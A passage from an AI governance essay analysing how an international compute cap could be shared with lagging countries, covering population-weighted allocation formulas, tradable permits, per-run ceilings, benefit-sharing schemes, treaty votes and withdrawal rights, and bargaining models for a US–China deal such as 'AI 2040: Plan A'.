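The table does the same for China, with 15% of compute and 17% of population, and for all other countries combined. The last column is based on a doubling of the world's total compute, with the present total set at 100 units.

| w | United States | China | All others | US units if the total has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 150 |
| 0.25 | 57% | 16% | 27% | 115 |
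| 0.5 | 40% | 16% | 44% | 79 |
| 1 | 4% | 17% | 79% | 8 |

If total compute stayed fixed, the United States would have to give up nearly half of its compute by the halfway point. If the total doubled by then, American use would rise slightly, from 75 units to 79, even though its share would fall just as much.

Growth therefore makes this design much easier for incumbents to accept. The world's compute would have to grow about 18-fold for the United States to reach w = 1 without switching off any chips. Plan A, a 2026 scenario by Larsen and colleagues for slowing AI down, has countries limit growth to one doubling a year, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox. At that rate, 18-fold growth takes just over four years. But a limit that allows so much growth in that time is weak, so making the formula easier on the United States also makes it less effective at slowing AI.

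China gains surprisingly little in the table, while India and Africa gain far more. China's share of large clusters is already close to its share of population, so moving from one to the other hardly changes its allowance. Raupach and Davis found the same for carbon, where the cuts China needed to make barely depended on w. China might still like the formula because it shrinks the American share.

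Even a small w substantially increases the shares of the countries furthest behind. If Africa has 1% of the world's compute and 18.5% of its people, setting w = 0.1 raises Africa's share of compute to 2.75%, nearly three times as much, and lowers the American share from 75% to about 68%. Negotiators who could not agree on population as the final goal might still agree to move a tenth of the way toward it.

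The schedule also needs some care. If w rises by 0.05 a year for 20 years, the American share drops from 75% to 71.5% in the first year, and total growth of 5% is enough to make up for it. In the last year the share drops from 7.7% to 4.2%, and the total would have to grow by 84%. The United States would therefore face its largest proportional cut when it had the least to gain by staying in the treaty. Reducing its share by about 13% every year instead would keep the proportional cuts equal.

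Someone also has to measure the starting shares. Epoch AI estimates that China's share is just over 5% when counted by owner rather than location. From 5%, China's share would more than double to 11% by w = 0.5, so its negotiators would have to choose between a higher starting point and a faster rise. Customs records can help, but smuggling distorts them. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An inspectorate would need to count the chips in data centres rather than rely on government reports.

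Countries could also game the starting date by stockpiling chips shortly before it. Setting the date in the past would prevent this, but would penalise followers whose data centres had opened since then.

A much simpler version would count electricity. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post from August 2026, proposes that the United States and China limit the gigawatts of new data centres that each may build. Other countries "could be allowed to build more" to serve their own people. Governments would declare their largest sites, which satellites can see, and inspectors would visit them and keep accounts of chips and memory. One gigawatt can run about 700,000 H100s, so the limit would be easy to state. But it would apply only to new data centres, so the incumbents would keep everything they had already built. A gigawatt also buys more computing power with each new generation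 of chips, so under an equal limit, whoever has the most efficient chips would get the most computing power.

### Permits that countries can trade

Permits put a price on compute. A regulator sets a total, gives or sells permits that add up to it, and lets holders trade. Anyone who uses more than their permits cover pays a penalty.

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a 2026 World Economic Forum article by Christoph, proposes permits weighted by risk. A regulator would first decide which training runs were high-stakes, using compute and other signs of ability, and would cap the total compute for those runs in a given period. Independent evaluators would give each developer a multiplier. A careful developer with a multiplier of 0.8, for example, would need permits for 8 x 10^26 FLOP to do a run of 10^27, while a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need permits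 for 1.5 x 10^27. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system.

Christoph wants to reward safety work financially, and a price might well do that better than a voluntary promise. But the multiplier may not help followers. The richest companies can hire the most safety researchers and prepare best for evaluations, so they might pay less per FLOP than a newcomer in Brazil. Christoph would reduce this problem by spending some of the auction revenue on evaluation and auditing in countries that lack them. The multipliers also loosen the cap. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, together they could use 25% more compute than the permits seemed to allow.

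Christoph admits that a regulator might issue too many permits, as the European Union did in the early years of its carbon market, when prices crashed. He also admits that developers might split their work into pieces that each stay below the threshold, and that governments might use monitoring to spy on companies. Europe later tightened its cap, and Christoph reports that the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. But a carbon regulator has time to correct its mistakes, because one factory that cheats for a year does little damage. A random audit that discovers a dangerous training run after it has finished may come too late. Trading would therefore also need a limit on the size of each run, or one rich buyer could collect enough permits for a run larger than any before.

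Whether followers get anything depends on how the regulator hands out permits. Plan A sells permits to the highest bidder. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that under such a scheme a small group would still own the compute, while the public would receive only the proceeds. It lists as a practical advantage that companies would find it harder to avoid paying, because they must buy permits before they build.

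Free permits can favour incumbents even more. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a system for a different purpose, making companies run their models more efficiently to save energy and help smaller firms. They would limit the power used for running models, but not for training. Each company's free permits would equal its output times an efficiency benchmark times an "assistance factor" that the regulator could raise or lower.

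Suppose an incumbent's output is 100 units, a follower's is ten, and the benchmark is 0.9. If both have an assistance factor of 1, the incumbent gets 90 permits and the follower nine, the same ten-to-one ratio as their output. Bornstein and Bedi intend this, because they think it would be unfair to give OpenAI, with its hundreds of millions of users, the same number of permits as a small company like Harvey AI. That is reasonable if the aim is to save electricity without cutting off customers. But it does almost nothing to help followers, since the companies with the most customers get the most permits, and a company that grows gets more. A regulator could set the follower's assistance factor at 3 and the incumbent's at 1, but then the help would come from that choice and not from the formula. Bornstein and Bedi would also measure output in FLOP, so a company that used more FLOP for the same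 answers would count as producing more.

Their mathematics contains a more general warning. In their model, a company uses

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

units of compute, where k describes how quickly extra compute reduces errors, a is the cost of a unit and b is the price of a permit. The company's own allowance does not appear in the formula. With k = 1 and both costs at 0.01, a company uses about seven units. If its allowance is ten, it sells three. If the regulator doubles its allowance to 20, it still uses seven and sells 13.

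In that model, a larger allowance makes a follower richer without giving it any more compute. In practice, a company that can't get a loan might spend the money from its permits on chips, and a government that wants computers for its army may refuse to sell at any price. But many countries would probably still sell their extra permits, because a permit is worth most to whoever can make the most money from it, and at present that is usually an American company.

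At w = 0.5 in the table, with total compute fixed, the United States would need permits for another 35 units to keep using what it uses now. The other countries, excluding China, would hold permits for 44. American companies could therefore buy about four-fifths of those permits and return the chips to where they were. They could probably afford to, since five of them raised their combined share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

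Kenya might be happy with that outcome if it wanted money for hospitals. India, which wants to build its own models, would have to keep its permits. A treaty could stop governments from selling more than, say, a quarter of their allowance, or let them lease permits for only a year at a time so that they couldn't sell permits their countries might need later. Either rule would reduce the income of countries that had no other use for the permits.

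Saving permits is also riskier for compute than for carbon. Bornstein and Bedi let companies save unused permits, as carbon markets often do. If a follower saved its permits for nine years, it could use ten years' worth of compute in the tenth. Inspectors could then face a sudden surge, so unused permits should probably expire after a year or two.

### One ceiling, different totals

A treaty can also set separate limits for training runs and chips. Every country would face the same per-run cap, while its total chip allowance would depend on need, population, or a formula like the one above. Of the four designs, this one best reflects the difference between total compute, which countries can divide among themselves, and dangerous runs, which endanger everyone wherever they happen.

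Suppose each training run is capped at 10^26 FLOP, and the United States is allowed ten million H100s, India one million and Kenya 50,000. If each country used all its chips for training for a year, the United States could do about 1,260 runs of the maximum size, India 126 and Kenya six. All three could build a model at the limit, which is much more than Kenya could hope for today. The followers' chip allowances could then rise over time without any run exceeding 10^26 FLOP.

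Large differences would remain. Two countries with equally good models may get very different results if one has ten times the chips. The United States, for example, could use its extra chips for experiments, or let its models work longer on each question. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the growing shift of compute from training to running models as one reason training compute should not be the only measure.

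Besides counting chips, inspectors would have the harder job of finding out what the chips were used for, because a developer could divide a forbidden run into several legal ones, each starting where the last had stopped. A separate limit on further training, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would help if inspectors could trace which model each run started from.

A bigger total also lets a country break the rule faster. A country that abandoned the cap would need 19 months for a run of 10^27 FLOP with 50,000 H100s, but only 29 days with a million. The *AI breakout time* essay suggests that a pause with GPT-6 as the best permitted model might need a chip limit half as large as a pause with the older Fable 5.0 to leave the same amount of warning. To give followers many more chips, negotiators may have to lower the per-run cap for everyone or take chips away from the incumbents.

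There would also be more developers at the common ceiling. Spies could steal a model from any of them, and any of them might make a mistake or be tempted to slightly exceed the cap. These risks matter little if the cap is well below the dangerous level. But if the cap turns out to be too high, a treaty that brought ten countries up to it would have made things worse than one that brought two. Groups of followers could limit the number of developers by pooling their allowances in one shared project, as the bridge powers might.

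A small allowance can still support useful research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much compute went into a set of known algorithmic advances. Limiting researchers to eight H100s, or to the total compute that trained GPT-2 in 2019, would have ruled out only about half of those advances. A university in Kenya could therefore contribute with very few chips, but so could everyone else, and the resulting discoveries would make any fixed cap less restrictive. The need for compute is also growing, and if the trend continues to 2028, the median advance will take about 1,000 H100s and the smallest allowances will become a real handicap.

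### Allowances lent to foreign companies

A country can lose the use of its allowance without selling any permits, because under a treaty that counts chips by territory, a foreign company's data centre would count against the host country's allowance. If Google built one in Kenya to serve Europe, Kenya would get some jobs and tax revenue, and its official share of world compute would look much fairer than it was.

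Counting by owner would not solve this, because most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI points out. A company can rent them from a cloud provider in another country. Chinese companies do this, and American export controls generally allowed it when Epoch AI described the practice in April 2026. The United States added restrictions that November.

The treaty could count each chip against the allowance of its user's country. A similar method in climate accounting assigns emissions to the country that consumes a product. Raupach and Davis report that this method lowers China's emissions by up to 20% but makes only a small difference to how countries would share the carbon quota. The difference could be much larger for compute. Cloud companies would have to tell inspectors who their customers were, and a customer could conceal its nationality by using a local subsidiary.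 It might be simpler to count chips where they are located and require that local companies, universities and public services get, say, half of the computing power of any chips counted against the host country's allowance.

### What an allowance is worth without money or chips

All four designs give followers permissions that many of them would be unable to use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that a country without chips, large data centres and enough electricity cannot train its own frontier models just by adopting a national strategy or changing the law. It cites a 2024 study that found public cloud centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had centres offering AI chips. China and the United States together had nearly as many cloud regions with such chips (49) as all other countries combined (52).

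The World Bank paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) helps explain why cheap energy doesn't fix this. It models trade in computing power between 85 countries. Each country's costs depend on its electricity, hardware and data centres. The model then adds the costs of distance, because data takes time to travel, and of distrust, because buyers may demand a discount or refuse to send their data to a government they consider unreliable.

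Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost of computing, and its price is much the same everywhere, so costs differ between countries by only 12–20%. Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers, but other problems can cancel this small advantage. If a local operator in a developing country pays ten percentage points more for its capital than a large cloud company in a rich country, each chip costs another $0.29 an hour, about four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. That would add roughly $200 million to the cost of a 10^27 FLOP run, which takes about 700 million chip-hours on H100s.

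Distrust does even more damage. When Lokshin includes it, the cheap producers lose nearly all their potential exports to rich countries. The paper is about selling computing power abroad, so this result does not directly apply to a government that wants chips for its own hospitals. But a small country may need foreign customers to pay for a large data centre, and it may need a foreign government's trust to buy the chips at all.

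Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but it has only 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. If countries divided the world's present stock of chips equally by population, its seven million people would be entitled to about 17,000 H100s. Those chips would cost over $500 million and need about 24 megawatts, nearly five times what the country has. Without a lender and a willing supplier, Kyrgyzstan would benefit from its allowance mainly by selling it.

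Armenia shows the opposite problem. It is installing 50,000 AI chips as part of a $4 billion project, Lokshin reports. With about three million people, its equal share of today's stock would be only about 7,000 H100s. A rule based purely on population would have stopped one of the few small countries that had found the money and the chips, while reserving room for others that had neither. A treaty could avoid this by giving every country the same minimum allowance, large enough for one serious data centre. At 50,000 H100s each, minimums for 150 countries would come to 7.5 million, more than a third of the present world stock, if every country used its full allowance. Most could not do so for years, so incumbents would give up much less than that at first.

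## Would a share of the benefits make up for a limit?

A share of the benefits could make up for a limit for countries that mainly want good AI services. It would do less for countries that want control over the AI they use, and very little for countries that fear a stronger rival. The benefits might also never arrive, since a country that is behind would accept the limit immediately but depend on other countries' generosity for years.

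### What could the leaders share?

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research centre GovAI, lists three kinds of things leading countries could share: the resources that go into AI (chips, data, skilled people and know-how), access to finished systems, and money. The report covers benefit-sharing in general, not only as compensation for a cap.

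They also separate three motives for benefit-sharing. Some people want it to speed up growth in poorer countries. Others want technological self-determination, which means a country can develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. The third motive is geopolitical. A leading country may share AI to gain allies and customers, or to persuade others to accept safety rules.

In a cap treaty, the leaders would mostly have the geopolitical motive, and the followers would mostly have the other two. A leader that wants signatures has reason to offer the cheapest benefit that will get them, preferably one it can withdraw. But a follower that wants self-determination needs a substantial benefit that is hard for the leader to withdraw.

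Sharing access to finished models is fairly cheap, lets the developer watch for misuse, and could make a real difference to people with low incomes. In early 2025, moderate use of one of Anthropic's models by a software developer cost about $18 a month, which was 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. But prices were falling quickly, and people in more than 150 countries had already downloaded open models, so subsidizing access might partly pay for what the market would have provided anyway.

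Cheap access can also make dependence worse. Dennis and colleagues warn that a supplier could win concessions by threatening to cut off a model that a country's public services relied on. The supplier might also require customers to use its cloud service or forbid them to develop competing models.

Chips are more flexible, since their owner can train, adapt or run models on them. They are not much use without engineers, though, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were staying there in 2022. Sharing technology can also be dangerous. In some models of AI competition, it can bring a country close enough to the leader to tempt it into a race it would otherwise have avoided. A well-enforced per-run cap would reduce that temptation, so chips are probably safer to share with a cap than without one.

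Many governments need money, which they can spend on AI or on malaria nets. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* points out that heavy public debt leaves these countries little room for costly AI industrial policies, though they can still adopt AI. But even a government with enough money can't buy chips from a supplier whose own government forbids the sale.

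Here is how the main benefits match the complaints of countries that are behind:

| Benefit | Need for services | Dependence | No say over the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap access to a foreign model | Helps a lot | May make it worse | Does nothing |
| An open model and chips to run it | Helps, given engineers and electricity | Helps until the chips wear out | Does nothing |
| Money | Helps if someone sells the services | Helps only if someone sells chips | Does nothing |
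| Training for engineers and auditors | Helps slowly | Helps if they stay | Gives better arguments but no vote |
| Votes on the cap | Does nothing | Does nothing | Helps if the votes can change the outcome |

India's and China's fears about security are missing from the table because none of these benefits would do much about them.

As Cai and Guan warned, an open licence is not enough, because someone still has to run the model. In a UN University report, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) examine when an AI system counts as a digital public good, meaning open technology that serves development. When the report came out, the alliance that certifies digital public goods had not recognised any AI systems.

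### What do the draft treaties offer?

Draft treaties to cap compute contain very little about sharing benefits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) has one sentence on the subject, in which countries promise to collaborate in good faith on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI around the world. It sets no amounts or dates and makes no organisation responsible for distributing anything, so a country that received nothing would find it hard to prove that anyone had broken the treaty.

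Miotti's cap would also reduce the benefits available to share. It starts at 10^24 FLOP and covers the possession and use of AI systems as well as their development. DeepSeek-R1 is above that limit, so a clinic that relied on it would have to switch to a weaker model. The incumbents would lose far more than the clinic, so the cap would be unusually equal, but only because it would take good models away from everybody.

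Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found three incentives for countries to join: joint research, benefit-sharing and trade. They consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising, but the treaty they recommend includes neither. Their review excluded global inequality. Their treaty would restrict followers less than a strict cap, because developers could exceed the threshold if their models passed audits. But national AI safety institutes would do much of the judging, and most followers don't have one.

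The trade incentive in their review would have countries that met the safety standard restrict trade in AI products with those that did not. That might well persuade a follower to sign, but the follower would be avoiding a penalty rather than receiving compensation.

The most concrete offer is in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote to accompany a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. The treaty's agency would by default approve sales of AI chips between members, and would track the chips. It would by default block sales to non-members. Sales of chip-making machines would not be approved by default, even between members. The agency would first assess the risk of the buyer diverting the machines or leaving the treaty.

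The draft treaty has different rules for chips and the machines that make them because chips are useful for only a few years. A country that joined, built up a chip industry and then left could keep making chips outside the treaty for much longer. That is a good safety reason, but a country that is behind might still feel it was being put in a second tier. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States could keep their chip factories, under inspection, without first showing that they were unlikely to leave. A newcomer would have to convince the agency of this before it could buy the machines.

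The same draft restricts research into better chip fabrication and more efficient chips. The rule would also apply to TSMC and Nvidia, but it would do the most harm to countries that still have the most to invent. China might be unable to buy advanced chipmaking machines and also face restrictions on developing its own.

The value of the chip offer depends on what a country could buy before joining. Exporters now need an American licence to send advanced chips to most buyers in Brazil or Malaysia, so a presumption of approval would be a real improvement for those countries. A country that could already buy freely would gain little and would lose the option of buying chips without joining. Dennis and colleagues warn of a cynical version of this bargain, in which leading states introduce new trade controls and then offer relief from them as a benefit.

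Compulsory dues, on a scale similar to the UN's, would pay for the agency's regular work, including inspections. Help with using safe AI would depend on voluntary contributions, which suggests it is a lower priority. In their shorter plan for the same institute, Scher and colleagues suggest attracting members with security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed uses. They also mention economic sanctions and visa bans in case those are not enough.

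### Shared chips and joint purchases

Governments and companies already have a few schemes for spreading AI more widely, though none of them compensates anybody for a cap. Most of these figures come from Dennis and colleagues:

| Scheme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| US Export-Import Bank financing, 2020 to 2023 | Nearly $8 million | Poorer countries' purchases of American AI |
| Canadian and British "equal compute network" | $10 million | Access to computing power |
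| British, Canadian, American and Gates Foundation programme with African partners | $100 million | AI for development in Africa |
| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | $100 million | Training and wider access |
| Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 in Kenya | $1 billion | Digital projects, including an innovation lab |
| India's domestic AI programme | $1.3 billion | Shared compute, training and other AI work |

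These figures are sums of money and don't measure results. Dennis and colleagues conclude that none of the schemes they found comes close to a comprehensive global one. All six together would cost about $2.5 billion, less than a third of the price of the chips for a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP.

The Canadian and British network shows what a small scheme can do. $10 million buys 320 H100s at about $31,000 each, if none of it goes on buildings, electricity or staff. Those chips might be enough to answer a national health service's questions, but they would take 25 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

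Countries could get more from their money by pooling it, as European states did for particle physics at CERN. *Compute as Power* (Connerly, 2026) reports that speakers at a Duke University conference argued that a shared pool could give each member access to more compute than it could afford alone and make it less dependent on one foreign cloud company. The pool would need rules on who may join, who pays, who gets chip time and how to settle disputes. Without such rules, the largest contributors might take control.

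For example, suppose 20 countries share 10,000 H100s and one rich member pays 60% of the cost. If chip time is divided in proportion to contributions, that member can use 6,000 chips and the others average 210 each. If the countries instead divide half of the time equally and half by contribution, the rich member gets 3,250 chips and the others average 355. The second rule is better for the poorer members only if the rich one still joins.

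Another idea is a buyers' alliance modelled on Gavi, which pools money from governments and foundations to buy vaccines for poorer countries. Fabro Steibel, who runs a Brazilian technology institute, proposed a "Gavi for AI" at a UN forum on 25 June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). One group would manage the money, another would decide what to buy, and a third would decide how to share it. Steibel said Gavi was responsible for more than a third of the vaccines bought worldwide each year. A Canadian official on the same panel said countries can bargain better as a group.

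Bargaining power may not help them much when chips are scarce. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI told the panel that everyone needs more compute. A chipmaker with a long queue of rich customers has little reason to give a discount. Gavi ran into this problem during the pandemic. COVAX, which it helped run, aimed to deliver two billion doses of Covid vaccine by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and India, home of COVAX's main supplier, held back exports for months. An AI alliance could easily face both richer buyers and export restrictions at once. It would work much better under a treaty that guaranteed export licences for its members' chips.

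It would also need steady donors. On the day Steibel spoke, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the United States would stop funding Gavi. Other donors and lenders still promised Gavi more than $9 billion over five years, but it had asked for $11.9 billion.

A fund would depend less on donors if its money came from permits for large training runs, as Christoph suggests for auditing. No such scheme exists, but if companies did ten runs of 10^27 FLOP a year at $1 billion each, permits that added 10% to the cost would raise $1 billion a year. A quarter of that could buy 8,000 H100s, enough for one run of 10^26 FLOP a year, or pay 2,500 auditors $100,000 each.

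The auditors might be the better purchase, because a government with its own evaluators can judge whether the incumbents are exaggerating the danger and can check foreign models before putting them in schools and hospitals. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend that countries build this ability before adopting open AI systems. Countries too small to do it alone could share a regional institute, an idea Scholefield and colleagues mention in their review.

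Permit revenue depends on companies continuing to do large runs. If a stricter treaty banned those runs, the fund would lose its income just when followers were giving up the most.

### Who would trust the promise?

Leaders have more reason to be generous before a follower signs than afterwards, and their record on aid is not encouraging. The UN has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that in 2023. They add that a broken promise can leave a country more dependent than if it had been promised nothing, because it may have planned around help that then stopped.

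Suppose the leaders promise a follower $1 billion a year for ten years, and each year there is a 10% chance that the payments stop for good. The expected total, in billions of dollars, is

0.9 + 0.9^2 + ... + 0.9^10 = 5.9.

So a follower that cared only about the expected amount should prefer $6 billion paid in advance to a promise of $10 billion. To make the promise worth $10 billion to the follower, the leaders would have to offer about $17 billion.

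Payment in advance moves the risk to the leaders, since the follower might take the money and then ignore the cap. The two sides could reduce that risk by moving in stages, with the leaders delivering part of the benefits each time before the limit tightens. The leaders could also pay in things that are hard to take back. A new US administration could quickly end a subsidised subscription, but it could not easily remove a power station or data centre already built in the follower's country.

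Alternatively, a third party could hold the benefits. The leaders might put all ten years' money into a fund, which would release a payment each year once inspectors confirmed that the follower had kept to the cap. This would work only if the leaders didn't control the inspectors. Dennis and colleagues describe a version in which an intergovernmental fund would own shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends, so its income would rise if the companies prospered.

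Access to a model is harder to entrust to a third party. A neutral country could keep a copy of an incumbent's older model and run it for followers if the incumbent cut them off. That would have helped Europeans in June 2026, when they lost access to Anthropic's best models. But the host would need a lot of chips and very good security, and it would have to be willing to defy the United States.

Companies can make commitments too. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, AI companies would promise early on to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI once had a similar rule, which limited its investors' returns and reserved the excess for a non-profit, but it dropped the limit in 2025. A strict cap might also prevent the windfall, since profits that large might require AI that the treaty forbids.

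Some researchers hope that AI could make promises more reliable. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that would refuse instructions to breach a treaty. If governments used such agents to process export licences, an official might find it harder to block a promised shipment, although a government that wanted to break a promise could switch the agents off. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could commit itself to using powerful AI with restraint, notes that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour. It also notes that the ability to make credible commitments might help adversaries coerce the United States into making them.

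### Votes and the right to leave

Voting rights would let followers defend their interests after signing. The MIRI draft sets up a 15-member executive council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each get a seat, and the other ten go to elected countries from around the world. No member has a veto. Eight votes can approve a lasting change to the FLOP thresholds, and ten can allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine, if the agency's head considers them safe. In principle, the elected members could outvote all five permanent ones.

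By contrast, Scher and colleagues would begin with a council of only the United States and China and expand it as necessary. They argue that an agreement can respond faster if fewer countries have to approve changes. That may be true, but most countries that are behind would have no vote on a limit that applied to them.

Voting to share benefits doesn't force anyone to deliver them. A council could award Kenya 50,000 chips, and the United States could still refuse to export them. A country that is behind might therefore insist on a right to leave the agreement if the benefits don't arrive.

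The MIRI draft allows a country to withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events related to the treaty endanger its supreme interests. It's not clear that late deliveries would qualify. Before leaving, the country would have to hand over or disable its advanced chipmaking machines and every cluster of more than 16 H100s. Other states could still sabotage or attack its AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superhuman AI. These rules stop a country from collecting chips as a member and then misusing them, but they also mean a follower whose benefits never came could leave with fewer chips than it had when it joined.

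Even without those penalties, leaders might not take a threat to leave seriously. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a pause between two countries to examine when one would really restart development after the other had cheated. In its illustrative example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both hold back and 1.0 if both race. Suppose the leader respects the pause but stops paying the follower. If the follower leaves and starts a race, its payoff falls from 2.5 to 1.0, so the leader may expect it to stay without being paid. The numbers are invented, but the same problem would arise under any cap that made the follower safer.

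A smaller penalty would be more credible. If the leader failed to deliver 10,000 chips, the treaty could reduce the leader's own allowance by 20,000 until it delivered them. Inspectors would already be counting chips in the leader's data centres, and nobody would have to exceed the per-run cap to enforce the deal. The ozone treaty has a milder rule of this kind, which protects countries from penalties while they are still waiting for help.

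A cap that binds the leading countries also makes their promises to share the benefits a little more credible. Without a cap, a leader might develop AI so powerful that it no longer needed anyone's cooperation and could break its promises without consequences. A capped leader would still need the followers to hold back next year, so it would have a reason to keep sharing the benefits with them.

### Benefits and power

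Sharing benefits makes another country better off but, unlike sharing power, does little to change which countries can put pressure on others. A subsidy for medical AI is a benefit, while a chip factory or a vote that can block a lower cap is a form of power. The distinction isn't sharp, because enough money also buys influence.

A share of the benefits might be enough for Fiji, which mainly needs reliable access to someone else's model. India wants its own models and has a rival with better ones, and it turned down a similar bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A larger subsidy would probably not persuade it to accept a limit on AI, but a permanent seat on the council and a secure supply of chips might.

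A modest share of power can also make the benefits last. To back up a foreign AI service, a country needs engineers, chips and an older model, but these would not let it train a frontier model quickly. Leading countries could therefore give those behind a good deal of independence at fairly little risk.

Countries that shared chips would probably want monitoring devices in them. Dennis and colleagues warn that such conditions can undermine the self-determination that the sharing was supposed to promote. Countries that are behind would have much less to complain about if the chips in Virginia and Texas had the same devices.

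## Would the leaders accept a deal that lets followers catch up?

A leading country would probably let a rival catch up only if it thought going on without a deal was very dangerous. It would also want to know what it would have left if the deal fell apart.

### What each side would need

Suppose two countries are racing to build powerful AI. If they keep racing, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If there is no disaster, the leader expects to get 80% of the power that AI brings, and the follower expects 20%. A deal to slow down would reduce the chance of disaster to 5%.

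Allowing for that risk, the leader can expect 0.8 x 0.8 = 64% of future power without a deal. With one, it has a 95% chance of enjoying whatever share the deal gives it. It should therefore sign only if its share is at least

0.8 x 0.8 ÷ 0.95 = 67%.

The follower needs at least 17% of future power (0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.95). The two minimums add up to 84%, which leaves 16 points to bargain over. The follower could gain ground, getting up to a third, but the leader would refuse an equal split.

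If the follower instead expects parity without a deal, it needs 0.5 x 0.8 ÷ 0.95, or 42%, while the leader still needs 67%. Together they need 109%, so no deal can satisfy both. Their expectations of 50% and 80% can't both be right, since they add up to 130%, but both governments may be sincere.

Greater danger makes both of them easier to satisfy:

| Chance of disaster without a deal | Leader needs | Follower expecting 20% needs | Follower expecting 50% needs |
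|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 19% | 47% |
| 20% | 67% | 17% | 42% |
| 30% | 59% | 15% | 37% |
| 50% | 42% | 11% | 26% |
| 75% | 21% | 5% | 13% |

If the follower expects parity, a deal becomes possible once the chance of disaster reaches about 27%. The leader would accept an equal split only once that chance reaches about 41%.

The two countries can reach a deal without agreeing about the danger. A follower that expected 20% from racing and thought racing no riskier than a deal would ask for 20% instead of 17%, which would still leave plenty to bargain over. But a leader that saw no extra risk in racing would ask for 80%, leaving only three points to bargain over. Convincing the leader of the danger therefore matters more than convincing the follower.

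The two countries' real expectations may be as incompatible as the ones in the example. The United States has about nine times China's AI compute, so it could reasonably expect to stay well ahead. But David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, said China was only "three to six months" behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. China also leads in batteries, solar panels, industrial robots and electricity generation. Given this, a Chinese leader could expect parity.

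### AI 2040: Plan A

One detailed plan would deliberately let China catch up. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the scenario by Larsen and colleagues that includes auctions of compute permits. They present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Both countries pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal.

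Each country would declare its compute and let the other's inspectors audit its data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites it could audit, and China would have similar confidence about American chips. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says all frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and provide access to their models. Chinese companies would therefore get American research and years to use it, though not American chips. American companies could no longer protect their lead by keeping their methods secret.

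The case for giving up so much depends on how dangerous the race is, and much of the argument about Plan A is about that danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI under present conditions, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of an interview with him. In a worked example, his group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development goes at full speed. On the last row of the table, the leader needs only 21% of future power, so an equal split would be a very good deal for it. Somebody who puts the danger at 10% would see the same split as a huge and needless concession.

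A leader also has to consider what happens if the deal fails. By the plan's own estimate, there is a 48% chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. By then the follower would have the leader's research. Suppose that in the invented example the deal has a 48% chance of collapse, after which the two race from level positions with a 20% chance of disaster. To accept the deal, the leader would need 91% of future power if it held, which is impossible under a deal that lets the follower catch up. Even if racing carried a 50% chance of disaster, the leader would need 57%, still more than half.

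The plan's defenders could answer that the years gained for safety research would make a later race less dangerous. That may be right, but it would be hard to prove to a president in advance. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog also suspected that China might sign and secretly continue its own work, because slowing America down would benefit it even if the secret project failed.

### Refused in Washington, resented in Beijing

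Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms making Plan A attractive to China are "precisely the concessions" Washington is most likely to refuse. But he thinks a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment". Inspections can show whether a country is keeping its promises, but they can't make it want to keep a promise that serves its rival.

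Friedman also doubts that China's leaders would accept a deal once they understood the danger. They might understand it and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that foreigners could inspect. A frightened American president could not put the deal into effect by order alone, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

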